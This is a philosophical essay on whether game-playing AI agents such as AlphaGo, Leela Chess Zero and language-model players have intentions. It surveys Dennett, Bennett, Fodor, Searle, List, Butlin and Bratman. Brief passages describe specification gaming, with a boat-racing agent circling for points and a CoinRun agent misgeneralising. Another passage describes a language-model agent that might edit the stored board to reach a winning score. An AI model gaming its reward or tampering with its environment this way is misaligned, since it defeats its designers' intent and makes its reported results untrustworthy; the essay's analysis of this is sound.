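# Whether score-maximising game-playing agents have intentions, and at what level of description

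## Score-maximising agents and the meanings of intention

A score-maximising agent is a program built or trained to make the moves that bring the highest total score it can reach. Chess and Go engines are the familiar examples. Others play video games, and language models now play board games when asked. Players and commentators describe all of these programs as having purposes, saying for example that an engine wants the centre or is setting a trap. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such descriptions are ever literally true and, if so, which ones are.

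A single chess move shows the difficulty. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. No other first move wins. A neural network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero finds the knight move in one pass from position to move, without an outside program searching through the continuations.

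If the network intended anything by that move, it may have intended to put a knight on g6, to draw the pawn there, to mate on h4, to win the game, or to get whatever score its training assigned to a win. These possible intentions describe the same behaviour at different levels, from the single output to the result of the game, and someone who accepts one of them need not accept the rest.

### How a score picks a move

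Reward is the number a learning agent receives after a move or at the end of a game, and training uses it to adjust the agent. The total score is the sum of the rewards over a game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. AlphaGo's reward was zero for every move before the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It did not depend on the margin of victory or the number of captured stones.

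A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that turns a game situation into a move. AlphaGo's policy networks give every legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues let one of them play against earlier versions of itself and, using the result of each game, changed its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) in proportion to

z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a | s) is the probability the network gave move a in position s, ρ is the weights, and z is the final result, +1 or −1. After a win, every move the network played becomes slightly more probable in the position where it occurred, and after a loss, slightly less probable. A blunder in a won game therefore gains probability along with the good moves, and their probabilities diverge only over very many games. The procedure never labels one move as the means and another as the end.

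A value estimate is a forecast of the result from a given position. In AlphaGo a separate value network supplies it, having learned to predict who wins when the policy plays against itself. Chess engines usually express their forecast in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, as Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, explain. To turn centipawns into a chance of winning, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, use a standard formula:

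win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn comes out at about 59%.

With value estimates in hand, choosing a move is arithmetic. Suppose a chess program has two candidate moves, a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the program's estimates (invented here) are these:

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet rook move | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
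| Knight sacrifice | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |

The program plays the sacrifice. If the designers instead count a loss as −2, the rook move scores 0.10 and the sacrifice −0.10, so the program plays the rook move, even though the board and the estimates are the same. A spectator might call the first program bold and the second cautious, but they differ only in the value the designers gave to a loss.

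Search means working out possible continuations before choosing a move. AlphaGo simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each step, it follows the move with the highest sum of two numbers. The first is the move's average value in earlier simulations. The second is a bonus that is larger for moves the policy network rates as probable and shrinks the more often the move has been tried. At the end of the line, AlphaGo evaluates the position, partly with the value network and partly by quickly playing the game out to a finish, and uses the result to update the average value of every move in the line. When the simulations stop, it plays the move it has tried most often from the current position.

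### Searching, reacting and following an instruction

A program like AlphaGo uses estimates of its chance of winning as it plays, but the aim of winning did not shape all its parts equally. In the match version, the network that proposed moves to the search had learned to imitate human experts and had never received a reward for winning. Silver and colleagues found that it worked better in the search than the stronger network trained on results, presumably because human players consider a wider range of promising moves. The network trained on results contributed indirectly, by playing the games from which the value network learned.

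A trained policy can also play well without search, only reacting to each position with a move. A policy that Silver and colleagues trained on game results won 85% of its games this way against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

Strong play also doesn't mean that the player is computing a score. Once training ends and the weights are frozen, a policy receives no reward and need not calculate one. Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks on the judgements of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. One network estimates the win percentage of each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate, much as in the table above. Another learned only to predict the move that Stockfish would pick, and it outputs probabilities over moves but no value. It was also the weaker of the two, solving 65.7% of puzzles against 83.3% in a comparison of small models.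 Neither network received a reward, since both learned by copying Stockfish, so at most they are maximisers because they imitate one. A network could still compute something like a value internally without outputting it. Jenner and colleagues examined Leela's network to investigate a different question, whether it has learned to look ahead to future moves or relies only on rules of thumb about the current position.

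A language model told to win is a different case, because its goal is stated in its instructions. If it pursues a score during the game, that score is the one the instructions describe. Until recently, such models played too poorly for their moves to reveal much about their goals, because a blunder looks the same as a move made in pursuit of the wrong goal. The strongest model in *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3, had an Elo rating of about 758, where a higher rating means a stronger player. Bhaskar and colleagues give ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster at fast chess on the site Lichess. The two studies set their scales differently, so the gap between their ratings is only a rough measure of progress, but the later ratings are those of strong amateurs.

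### Designers, score and agent

The phrase "what the program was trained to do" can refer to what the designers wanted, what the training score rewarded, or what the finished agent aims at. Turning what the designers wanted into a score is the task of specification, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as conveying to a machine-learning system what its designers would like it to do. For many tasks, designers cannot easily express their intentions in precise mathematical language. According to Analytics India Magazine, researchers at DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, similarly distinguished an ideal specification (the "wishes"), a design specification (the "blueprint") and a revealed specification (the "behaviour").

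We infer an agent's aim from its behaviour, but several aims may fit what we observe. A program that has won all its training games may be aiming at victory, or at something else that happened to accompany victory in every game.

AlphaGo's training contains a mild example of a score that differed from what its designers wanted. Its imitation network was scored on how well it predicted a human expert's next move, and it was right in 57.0% of the test positions. Silver and colleagues wanted a program that wins, but reproducing an expert's mistake also raised the imitation score. They designed the next stage of training to replace predictive accuracy with what they called "the correct goal of winning games".

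In specification gaming, an agent earns a high score in a way the designers did not want, because the training score was a faulty measure of what they wanted. For example, a boat-racing program circled for bonus points and never finished the race. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the training score was correct but the agent competently pursues something else in new situations. An agent trained on the video game CoinRun, for instance, still ran to the end of the level after experimenters had moved the coin elsewhere.

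An agent that games its specification may be doing exactly what it aims to do, frustrating only its designers' intention. The natural repair would then be to correct the score. But when a goal has misgeneralised, the score contains no error to correct, and high marks in training have hidden the problem. A chess program trained only against weak opponents might come to aim at winning the queen, because against them this always led to winning the game. Its designers would see a perfect record until an opponent offered a queen as bait.

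### Three forms of intention

Philosophers use "intention" for three things, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates with the writing of the entry itself. The first is intention for the future, such as intending to complete the entry by the end of the month. The second is the intention with which someone acts, such as typing in order to write an introductory sentence. The third is intentional action, such as the typing itself. For the knight on g6, the corresponding questions are whether the network already intends to play the rook to h4, whether it moves the knight in order to give mate, and whether it moves the knight intentionally.

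The last question applies even to a program that only chooses moves, because programs can have accidents too. David Auerbach's *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (Nautilus, 2014) describes an example from the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Outside analysts disagreed about whether one of the machine's moves was weak or obliquely strategic. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's programmers, a bug had kept the machine from playing the move it had calculated to be best. The move it played is therefore a poor candidate for an intentional action, whatever standard one adopts for machines.

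Another move from the same match raises the question of the intention with which a move is made. In the sixth game Deep Blue gave up a knight for a pawn on e6 and won in nineteen moves. Kasparov had expected it to retreat, because he thought machines do not sacrifice a piece without a concrete result in sight. When it took the pawn at once, he concluded that the move "was already put in" (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*), meaning that a team of grandmasters had stored it in the machine's opening database. If he was right, the plan behind the sacrifice belonged to the people who had prepared the database. A sacrifice is the same on the board whether a program looks it up, finds it by search or produces it in a single pass of a network.

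Intentions for the future are the hardest to attribute to a purely reactive player. Leela's network receives each position as a separate input, so after the pawn has taken the knight, the network must find the rook move afresh. The players that Ruoss and colleagues built have the same limitation, which shows in won positions. Their training data counts every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, however long the mate takes. In one game against a human, a small version of the network passed over a knight check that would have mated in three moves and gave a different check, which led to mate in five. Because it had no record of its earlier moves, it could not be relied on to complete the longer line either. Such a player sometimes switches between winning plans until it draws or even loses, and Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to choose among moves that all looked overwhelmingly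 good.

These players lack commitment, which the philosopher Michael Bratman, among others, regards as essential to intention because it makes an intention more than the strongest desire of the moment. The lack is not always visible, since a player without memory will carry out a long plan as steadily as one that had resolved on it if each position makes the next step clear enough. An engine that searches has something closer to a plan, because it can report the principal variation, the best sequence of moves it has found for both sides. But it can drop that sequence at its next search, so the sequence is hardly a commitment.

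Philosophers disagree about how the three forms are related, and their answers affect what would count as evidence about a program. In 1963 Donald Davidson held that to state "the intention with which" someone acts is to redescribe the action in terms of the reason for it, not to name a separate state or event. The reason consists of a favourable attitude to actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. He later accepted that a person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, and that intention cannot be a mere redescription of something she is doing. Most philosophers since then have treated intention as a mental state and used it to explain the other two forms. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe disagree, and some of them hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little has happened so far. On the majority view,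 it makes sense to look inside a network for a state that represents the coming rook move and helps to produce the knight move, while on the Anscombean view the order in the sequence of moves deserves at least as much attention.

### Intention and intentionality

"Intention" is often confused with "intentionality", the philosopher's term for being about something. Intentions have intentionality, but so do other mental states, such as a belief about the rook or a fear of losing the queen. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes predicting a chess computer by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. In the paper's first footnote, he writes the broad notion with a capital I to distinguish it from the narrower one of what somebody intends to do.

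His working test for the wide notion is that an expression is Intentional if replacing one name of a thing with another name of the same thing can turn a true statement into a false one. Suppose a careless player with the black pieces wants to take the knight on g6, and capturing that knight allows mate. It does not follow that the player wants to take the piece whose capture allows mate. The same is true of intentions, so asking what a player intended always involves asking how to describe the move.

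Dennett claims that the chess computer is an Intentional system in the wide sense, meaning that people can explain and predict its play by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He adds that meeting this definition does not mean that a system really has beliefs and desires. One can therefore accept everything he claims there about the computer and still ask whether it intended its last move.

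## Philosophical arguments on whether a game-playing program has intentions

Dennett's argument begins with a person playing against a chess computer who wants to predict its next move. He distinguishes three ways of doing this, which he calls stances.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. One could in principle trace the effects of the electricity to the printed reply, but a computer has far too many parts for this to be practical. People take this stance mainly towards breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine will not answer because it is unplugged. A player who takes the design stance ignores the physics and follows the program, assuming that each component does its job. The components may be transistors or whole routines that propose strategies and test their consequences, so this stance offers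 several levels of description. It gives wrong predictions when something malfunctions, and Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

That leaves the intentional stance, in which the player works out the most rational move, given the goals of chess, its rules and the machine's information, and expects the machine to make it. The information can matter as much as the goals. For example, the best move may depend on whether the machine has information that its opponent can't see four moves ahead.

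Dennett admits that predictions from the intentional stance are precarious. They fail when the player is wrong about the machine's goals or information, when no single move is best, or when the player is too weak to find the best move. They also fail when the program has a flaw, and nobody can tell from the stance where the flaw will show. The analysts who looked for a deep purpose in Deep Blue's accidental move were taking the intentional stance, but only knowledge of the program could explain the move. Today's engines are stronger than any human, so nobody can use the stance to predict their moves exactly, though one can still use it to predict that they will win.

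Dennett calls the choice between the stances "pragmatic" and says none of them is intrinsically right or wrong. The same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing it. The prediction is also the same whether one says that the machine has beliefs and desires or only stored information and specified goals, because the calculation is the same.

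Dennett himself points out a limit to the argument. Predicting a move by assuming rationality takes the machine's intelligence for granted, which he compares to taking out a loan. A theory of how the machine works must repay the loan by explaining that intelligence through mechanisms that have none of their own. He also holds that successful predictions from the intentional stance neither confirm nor disconfirm any particular account of the machine's design. So on his view, successfully predicting a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win is no evidence that anything inside the computer corresponds to wanting to win.

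### Patterns that nobody needs to notice

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses an argument about data compression to reject the conclusion that goals attributed to a program for its opponents' convenience exist only in the opponents' heads. Dennett printed several pictures of the same five black bars, each made of 900 dots, some of which a computer had flipped at random. Transmitting a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If few dots are wrong, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot listing, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

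Information theory shows how the saving shrinks with noise. If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, then listing the exceptions takes on average at least 900 × H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Specifying which dots are wrong takes about 73 bits when 1% of them are wrong and about 730 when a quarter are. When half are wrong, it takes the full 900 bits and the bars are no longer there.

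One can apply the test to chess. Dennett estimates in a footnote that the intentional stance usually eliminates only about 90% of an opponent's legal moves. In a position with 30 legal moves, that leaves three. Specifying one move out of 30 takes about 4.9 bits, while specifying one out of three takes only 1.6. If the actual move is always among the three, the stance saves more than 130 bits over a game of forty moves. By this measure, the goal-directed pattern in the play is real even though the stance rarely picks out the exact move.

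Dennett's larger example is a chess player built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and all others turn off. Mathematicians have proved that a general-purpose computer can be built from such cells, and it could run any chess program. By one estimate, the machine would need around 10 trillion cells. An observer could predict the grid's future perfectly by applying the rule to every cell, since nothing in the grid is hidden. Someone who recognised the chess player could instead predict its next move by looking for White's best one, which takes a few moments of thought rather than a calculation over trillions of cells and hundreds of thousands of ticks. This prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the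 machine.

The example answers the objection that we ascribe goals to machines only because we do not know how they work, since here the physics is completely known and the pattern in the chess is still there. But Dennett calls his realism mild. He imagines two people who bet on the same data, one using a simple pattern and tolerating many errors, the other using a complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both may get rich, and there may be no ground for calling one pattern right and the other wrong. In chess, one bettor might assume that the program is trying to give mate, while the other has studied its preference for open files. If both make money, Dennett's test counts both patterns as real and need not settle which of them is the program's goal.

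### Thermostats and lookup tables

An obvious objection is that this view attributes intentions to too many things. We could say that a thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. Dennett allows this description, but his 1971 paper suggests why nobody needs it. The intentional stance is useful when predicting behaviour from a system's design is impractical, and a thermostat's design is easy to follow.

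However, what is impractical for one person may be easy for another. An engineer today might easily follow a chess program that baffled everyone in 1971, but it would be strange if the program had lost its goals since then. Dennett accepts some relativity of this kind, since he defines an Intentional system relative to a predictor and the predictor's methods. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) defend a similar relativity for reinforcement learning, which is training with rewards. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency, its capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, is relative to a reference frame.

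Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks to behaviour itself for a limit on attributing beliefs and desires. His "unity condition" permits such attributions only where they bring together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover every case, so there is no reason to add that the animal wants food. Suppose another animal gets food in many ways and in response to many different cues. These situations share only the fact that the animal can do something to get food, and one cannot describe the class without mentioning food. To allow for mistakes, Bennett also includes situations that merely seem like these to the animal's senses.

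The thermostat fails the test because all it does is respond to one kind of input with one kind of output. A good chess program passes because its moves can be grouped by what they achieve. A knight sacrifice on g6 and a quiet king move in a rook ending, for example, have no square, piece or shape on the board in common, but each gets the best available result.

A lookup table is harder to exclude. Chess players already consult tables that give the correct move in every ending with up to seven pieces. A table for the whole game would be impossibly large, but one can imagine it, containing only positions, each paired with a move. The winning entries would have nothing in common except that they win, so the table passes Bennett's test as easily as a program that searches. Bennett says his condition concerns only the degree and kind of complexity in patterns of behaviour, and the table and the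 program could behave identically.

A remark that Bennett quotes gives Dennett a possible reply: confirming a "much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against the intentional one. It is not clear that this reply works here. "Find the position and read off the move" is simple, but it predicts no move unless one also has the table, whereas "it will play to win" predicts a good deal without it. Anyone who denies that the table has goals must therefore appeal to something other than its behaviour. The candidates are what goes on inside a player and how it came to play as it does.

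### The queen that came out early

Critics who appeal to a program's internal workings often discuss a remark Dennett heard from a programmer, who said of a chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description fitted the program's play, but no instruction or stored sentence in the program was about getting queens out or doing anything early. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, relates the philosopher Robert Cummins's explanation of how this could happen. If the program prefers to move low-value pieces and also prefers aggressive moves, its more valuable pieces will tend to come out early, because the low-value ones can rarely do anything aggressive at that stage.

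Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of the opposing view, held that to believe or want something is to have an internal representation with that content that helps cause one's behaviour. Both he and Cummins treated the queen example as procedural knowledge, or know-how built into how the program works. According to Chandler, Fodor did not mind if people speak of beliefs and desires more loosely. He compared this with how people call impure liquids "water", although the H₂O in them is what quenches thirst. Similarly, he thought, ascribing a belief explains behaviour only where an internal representation helps cause that behaviour.

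Dennett replies that ascribing beliefs and desires to a system never implied anything about its internal processes. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, presents his example of a woman, Mary, and two robots. The first robot, Ruth, has internal processes modelled on Mary's. The second, Sally, produces the same outputs as Ruth from the same inputs but by a quite different method. Someone who ascribes Mary's beliefs and desires to the robots will predict the actions of both equally well. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett adds an account of how behaviour can be orderly without explicitly stated rules producing it. Evolution has shaped birds' wings to fit the principles of aerodynamics, but the wings contain no statement of those principles. A system that learns may likewise come to follow a good rule without representing it.

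Chandler tries to find a middle position by calling the program's aim a tacit desire. On his definition, a system tacitly desires an outcome if some trait of the system has the function of bringing that outcome about, and no internal state has the function of activating the trait for that purpose. The definition covers a fungus that strangles roundworms, which many readers will count against it. It also fits the program's early queen moves awkwardly. Bringing the queen out early is usually bad chess because the opponent can develop other pieces while attacking it, so the program's designers probably did not mean its preferences to have this effect. If they did not, early queen moves are a by-product of those preferences rather than their function, and the program does not tacitly desire them under Chandler's definition.

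The example bears on intention more than the discussion of belief suggests. In Cummins's reconstruction, the program chooses each queen move because the move is aggressive, never in order to have the queen out. If a programmer changed the opening position so that the pawns had aggressive moves, the queen would stay on its starting square, and a player who relied on the remark would be surprised. The remark therefore describes a real regularity in ordinary games but misstates the program's intention in moving its queen.

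Fodor's side has the stronger argument on this point. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person may have a reason for an action and perform it, but not for that reason, and that only a causal connection promises to explain the difference. Similarly, a program can have a consistent tendency that does not cause its behaviour. This does not establish Fodor's further claim that the cause has to be an explicit representation, something like a sentence in a code. A trained network might contain a pattern of activity that represents a future move and influences the present one without being like a sentence. Whether any network does is an empirical question.

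### Goals on loan from the makers

John Searle would deny that a program has intentions of its own even if researchers found exactly the right states inside it. He distinguishes the original intentionality of minds from the derived intentionality of artefacts. An encyclopaedia is about the world only because people wrote it and read it for their own purposes. On this view, a chess computer's internal states are likewise about the board, and its goal is to beat the opponent, only because people built it and use it to play chess. John Haugeland also discussed the distinction as it applies to artefacts, though Dennett counts him as an ally in doubting that human minds have original intentionality.

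Dennett answers with the example of a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where the local quarter-balboa has the same size and weight. If the new owners chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then the state that used to register a quarter now registers a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Most of his opponents would agree, because they think a vending machine's states have no real meaning anyway.

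Dennett then asks us to imagine someone who wants to survive in hibernation until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots for four hundred years without supervision. It will form projects of its own, some of which may go against its owner's interests. Searle would have to say that its goals are still only derived from its owner's. But biologists describe humans similarly, as machines that natural selection has built to preserve genes. If that kind of origin makes the robot's goals derived, it makes ours derived too, and we do not conclude that we have no goals. Dennett accepts the consequence that there may be no fact, beyond the best interpretation, about exactly what a person's mental state means.

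A defender of Searle can deny the comparison, since natural selection had no purposes to pass on. Dennett agrees that it had no foresight, but thinks we can still speak of the reasons for which it selected a trait. Bennett thinks both sides give too much weight to origins. He agrees with Dennett that what an animal wants depends on its relations to its surroundings as well as its insides. But he sees no reason why its wants should derive from the purposes of anything else, whether an owner or evolution. People explained one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution.

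A chess example gives Bennett some support here. Suppose a teacher buys a chess engine so that her pupils will gain confidence by beating it. She wants the engine to lose, but unless she changes its settings, anyone predicting its moves should still assume that it is playing to win. Her purpose therefore differs from the goal that explains the engine's play. The programmers did want it to win, but a program can also play as if it wanted something that nobody wanted. The CoinRun agent did this when it ran to the end of the level, and it could not have borrowed that goal from anyone.

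### Explanatory success as evidence

List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that the success of intentional explanations is evidence that a system is an agent, just as the success of gravitational explanations is evidence that gravity exists. Dennett sometimes defines an intentional system as anything that we can usefully and extensively predict from the intentional stance. List keeps Dennett's method but thinks this definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. He compares explanatory success to a driving licence, which indicates that the holder can drive but is not what makes them able to drive.

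List's version has an advantage with the lookup table because it treats successful prediction from the stance only as evidence of agency, and evidence can mislead. Someone who opens the table and finds only stored moves may reasonably set that evidence aside. If successful prediction defined agency, the table would count as an agent whatever was inside it. The two views also differ on the queen example, since on List's view a successful description of a program's play can still be false of the program.

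List therefore needs an independent account of what the evidence is evidence for. He defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent how things are, while desires represent a state to be achieved, rank possible states, or assign numerical values to them. List also asks whether such states make the difference to what the system does. A program that searches fits the definition quite closely, because it represents the board and assigns values to the positions it might reach. For a policy that only reacts, the definition does not settle whether anything in the network functions as a belief or a desire.

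List argues that talk of a program's goals is not redundant just because its algorithm explains every move, since the same objection would apply to people. A complete account of someone's neurons does not make it false that she voted for a party because she liked its policies, and it may be useless for explaining her vote. Intentional explanation also answers why an agent did one thing rather than another. To explain why a chess program took on e6 instead of retreating the knight, we need to compare what the two moves lead to, and a list of the network's weights does not supply that comparison.

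List is more cautious about language models, which may give inconsistent answers to different users or when a question is worded differently. Such a model may have no stable states that could count as beliefs. He cites an argument by Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a language model may still have such states, because a system trained only to predict text could benefit from an accurate internal picture of the world. They regard the question as largely empirical.

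### Learning what leads to what

The conditions so far mostly leave out how a player acquired its abilities. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, treats this history as decisive. He starts from a theory of Fred Dretske's, in which a bird that has learned to eat red pellets acts on something like a thought. The bird has an internal state that occurs when red pellets are in view, and learning has connected this state to pecking because the state indicates red pellets. A thermostat does not qualify, since its maker connected its parts and it learned nothing.

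Butlin objects that Dretske's theory would also count AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as an agent. AlexNet learned to output the label "panda" when its internal activity indicated a panda, but it does not seem to pursue any goal. Its outputs have no effect on which picture comes next, and during training it received the correct label for each picture. A system trained by reinforcement learning receives only a reward, and its outputs affect the situations it faces next. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where more reward is available. Butlin therefore proposes that an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively through a process that includes learning, and this process is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning an output's contribution to later success.

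His main example is a network that learned to play Atari video games, with the game score as its reward. It estimated the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s, and corrected the estimate after each action in the direction of the error

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards.

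The effect appears in the combination from the opening example, the knight sacrifice on g6 followed by the rook's checkmate on h4. Suppose a program learns by this method and treats the opponent's reply as part of the environment. Checkmate gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. γ is 1, both estimates start at 0, and the program corrects each by half of its error.

| After game | Value of knight move | Value of rook move |
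|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The knight move never earns a reward, and it gains value in the second game only because the rook move gained value in the first. Butlin calls this behaviour instrumental, since the system comes to produce an output because of what that output makes possible. He also accepts cruder methods, including one that averages the total reward that followed each action. By that standard, the AlphaGo policy trained on the results of its own games qualifies as an agent, even though its training credited every move in a won game, good or bad.

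Under this theory, a trained policy remains an agent after its designers freeze its weights, because learning still explains its moves. A network that learned to imitate an agent's moves is not an agent, which excludes the players that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's judgements. The theory also excludes programs that learn nothing and plan with a model that their programmers supplied, which would rule out most chess computers of the kind Dennett wrote about in 1971.

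The most contestable result is that if two networks happened to have identical weights, but one was trained by reward and the other by imitation, only the first would be an agent, even though both would play the same moves for the same internal reasons. Butlin accepts this, arguing that an account based only on what happens at the moment of choice would have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. Bennett's doubts about origins apply here too, and Butlin's argument is somewhat weaker if networks turn out to differ internally in how far they look ahead. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a rival condition based on looking ahead. It holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways, which a searching chess program has whatever its history.

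In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems trained by reinforcement satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which also search forward with a model of their environment are capable of something that can reasonably be called acting for reasons. In the case of the knight sacrifice, a reactive policy plays the move because similar moves led to success in training, whereas a searching program plays it because it has calculated that, in this position, the pawn must take and the rook then gives mate. The searching program comes much closer to having the intention with which a person would play the move.

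Minimal agency does not imply intention, since beings incapable of intentional action may still be genuine agents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Agency*. Butlin's 2022 paper denies even minimal agency to language models trained only to predict the next word, because their outputs during that training did not affect what they received next. Such a model might produce excellent chess moves by continuing the text of a game record, without being sensitive to whether the moves win. Developers now commonly train language models further with reinforcement learning, and models trained this way on tasks with many steps could meet Butlin's condition.

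### Plans that a program can drop

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman describes how the commitment he regards as essential to intention settles the present move and also organises what a person does later. Someone who has decided to take the train tomorrow stops comparing it with the car unless something important changes. She starts to think about tickets and turns down a lunch that would make her miss the departure. Bratman argues that people need such commitments because they have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

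Human chess players have plans of this kind. A player who has decided to attack on the queenside looks for ways to open lines there and does not consider moves that would close them. Some artificial planning systems have something similar. List quotes the computer scientist Tim Miller, who suggests that in classical planning programs the goals correspond to desires and the intermediate or "landmark" states to intentions.

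The line of play that a searching program has found is not such a commitment, since the program can drop it at the next move. AlphaGo came slightly closer to one. After each move it kept the part of its earlier search that was still relevant, so a continuation it had already explored had an advantage in the next search. This saved computation but did not commit AlphaGo to the continuation, which it would abandon as soon as the new simulations favoured something else.

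Whether such a program needs commitments depends on why people need them. In chess and Go, the position on the board contains almost everything relevant to the next move, so the program loses little by forgetting its previous plan. It also has the resources to deliberate again before every move. Reconsidering may even be an advantage, because the old plan may not have allowed for the opponent's latest move. This reasoning fails for the networks of Ruoss and colleagues, which drifted between equally promising winning plans. Committing to one plan would have solved the problem, but so would a score that counted the moves left until mate. In a game, sufficiently accurate values can therefore largely replace the commitments that people rely on.

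A language-model agent could come closer to meeting Bratman's requirements if it writes down a plan and rereads it before each move. For this to work, the written plan would have to make the model less likely to start over and lead it to reject moves that conflict with the plan. Researchers can test for both effects by altering the text.

A program without commitments can still have aims, and Bratman's own argument for this uses video games. He imagines an ambidextrous person who plays two games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, and she knows this. She tries for both anyway, to improve her chances of hitting one, and hits the first. She hit it intentionally, since she was trying to and succeeded through skill. But if she intended to hit it, then by symmetry she also intended to hit the other, and it would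 be irrational to intend two things that she knows cannot both happen. She is not irrational, so Bratman concludes that she intended neither, although she was aiming at each.

Double threats in chess have the same structure. A queen move may threaten both mate and the capture of a rook when the opponent can prevent only one. The program's search assigns value to both continuations, so if it then takes the rook, the capture is not accidental. On Bratman's view, one could say that the program was aiming at the rook, and even took it intentionally, without saying that, when it moved the queen, it intended to take the rook.

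### Accepting the rules

Another question is what "winning the game" can mean for a program. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Someone who only wanted the ball in the hole could carry it there. A golfer accepts rules that forbid the easy methods, because those rules make golf possible. Suits called this acceptance the lusory attitude, from the Latin word for playing.

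AlphaGo does not accept the rules of Go for the sake of the game. Its programmers restricted it to legal moves, so it never gives up an easier way of surrounding territory, and its training rewarded only the result, not the activity of playing. A language model with access to the computer that stores the position might be able to alter the position directly, an option AlphaGo lacked. If the model refrains, it may do so only because of its instructions or training, which is still not accepting the rules for the sake of the game.

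A player who fails Suits's condition can still have intentions. A prisoner forced to play chess may fully intend to checkmate his opponent while caring nothing for chess. But the condition affects which intentions we can ascribe. According to Suits, a cheat does not really win, because winning is possible only within the rules. If a program can make only legal moves, reaching the winning score always means winning the game. An agent that can also edit the board may reach that score without winning, in which case we cannot safely say that it intends to win.

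### Four players compared

The table applies these conditions to four players. The lookup table stores a best move for every position. The reactive policy and the searching program both learned from the results of games, but only the searching program works out continuations before it moves. The language-model agent has instructions to win, has had some reinforcement training and can keep notes. Most of the entries are inferences, because the philosophers wrote about other cases.

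| Condition | Lookup table | Reactive policy | Searching program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers can predict it by ascribing goals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it plays competently |
| Goals unify otherwise unrelated moves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it plays competently |
| An inner representation of the aim helps to cause the move | No | Open | Yes, for the lines it searches | Open; the goal is at least in its instructions |
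| Its goals are original, in Searle's sense | No | No | No | No |
| Explanatory success is good evidence of real agency | Doubtful, given what is inside | Some evidence | Good evidence | Some evidence, weakened by inconsistent answers |
| It learned to choose moves for what they lead to | No | Yes | Yes | Only if its training covered many-step tasks |
| It also searches forward with a model, and so can act for reasons | No | Not by any explicit search | Yes | Possibly, if it works through continuations |
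| It has commitments that constrain later moves | No | No | No | Possibly, if its notes have that effect |
| It accepts the rules for the sake of playing | No | No | No | No clear reason to think so |

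## Philosophical arguments on which description of a move is the intended one

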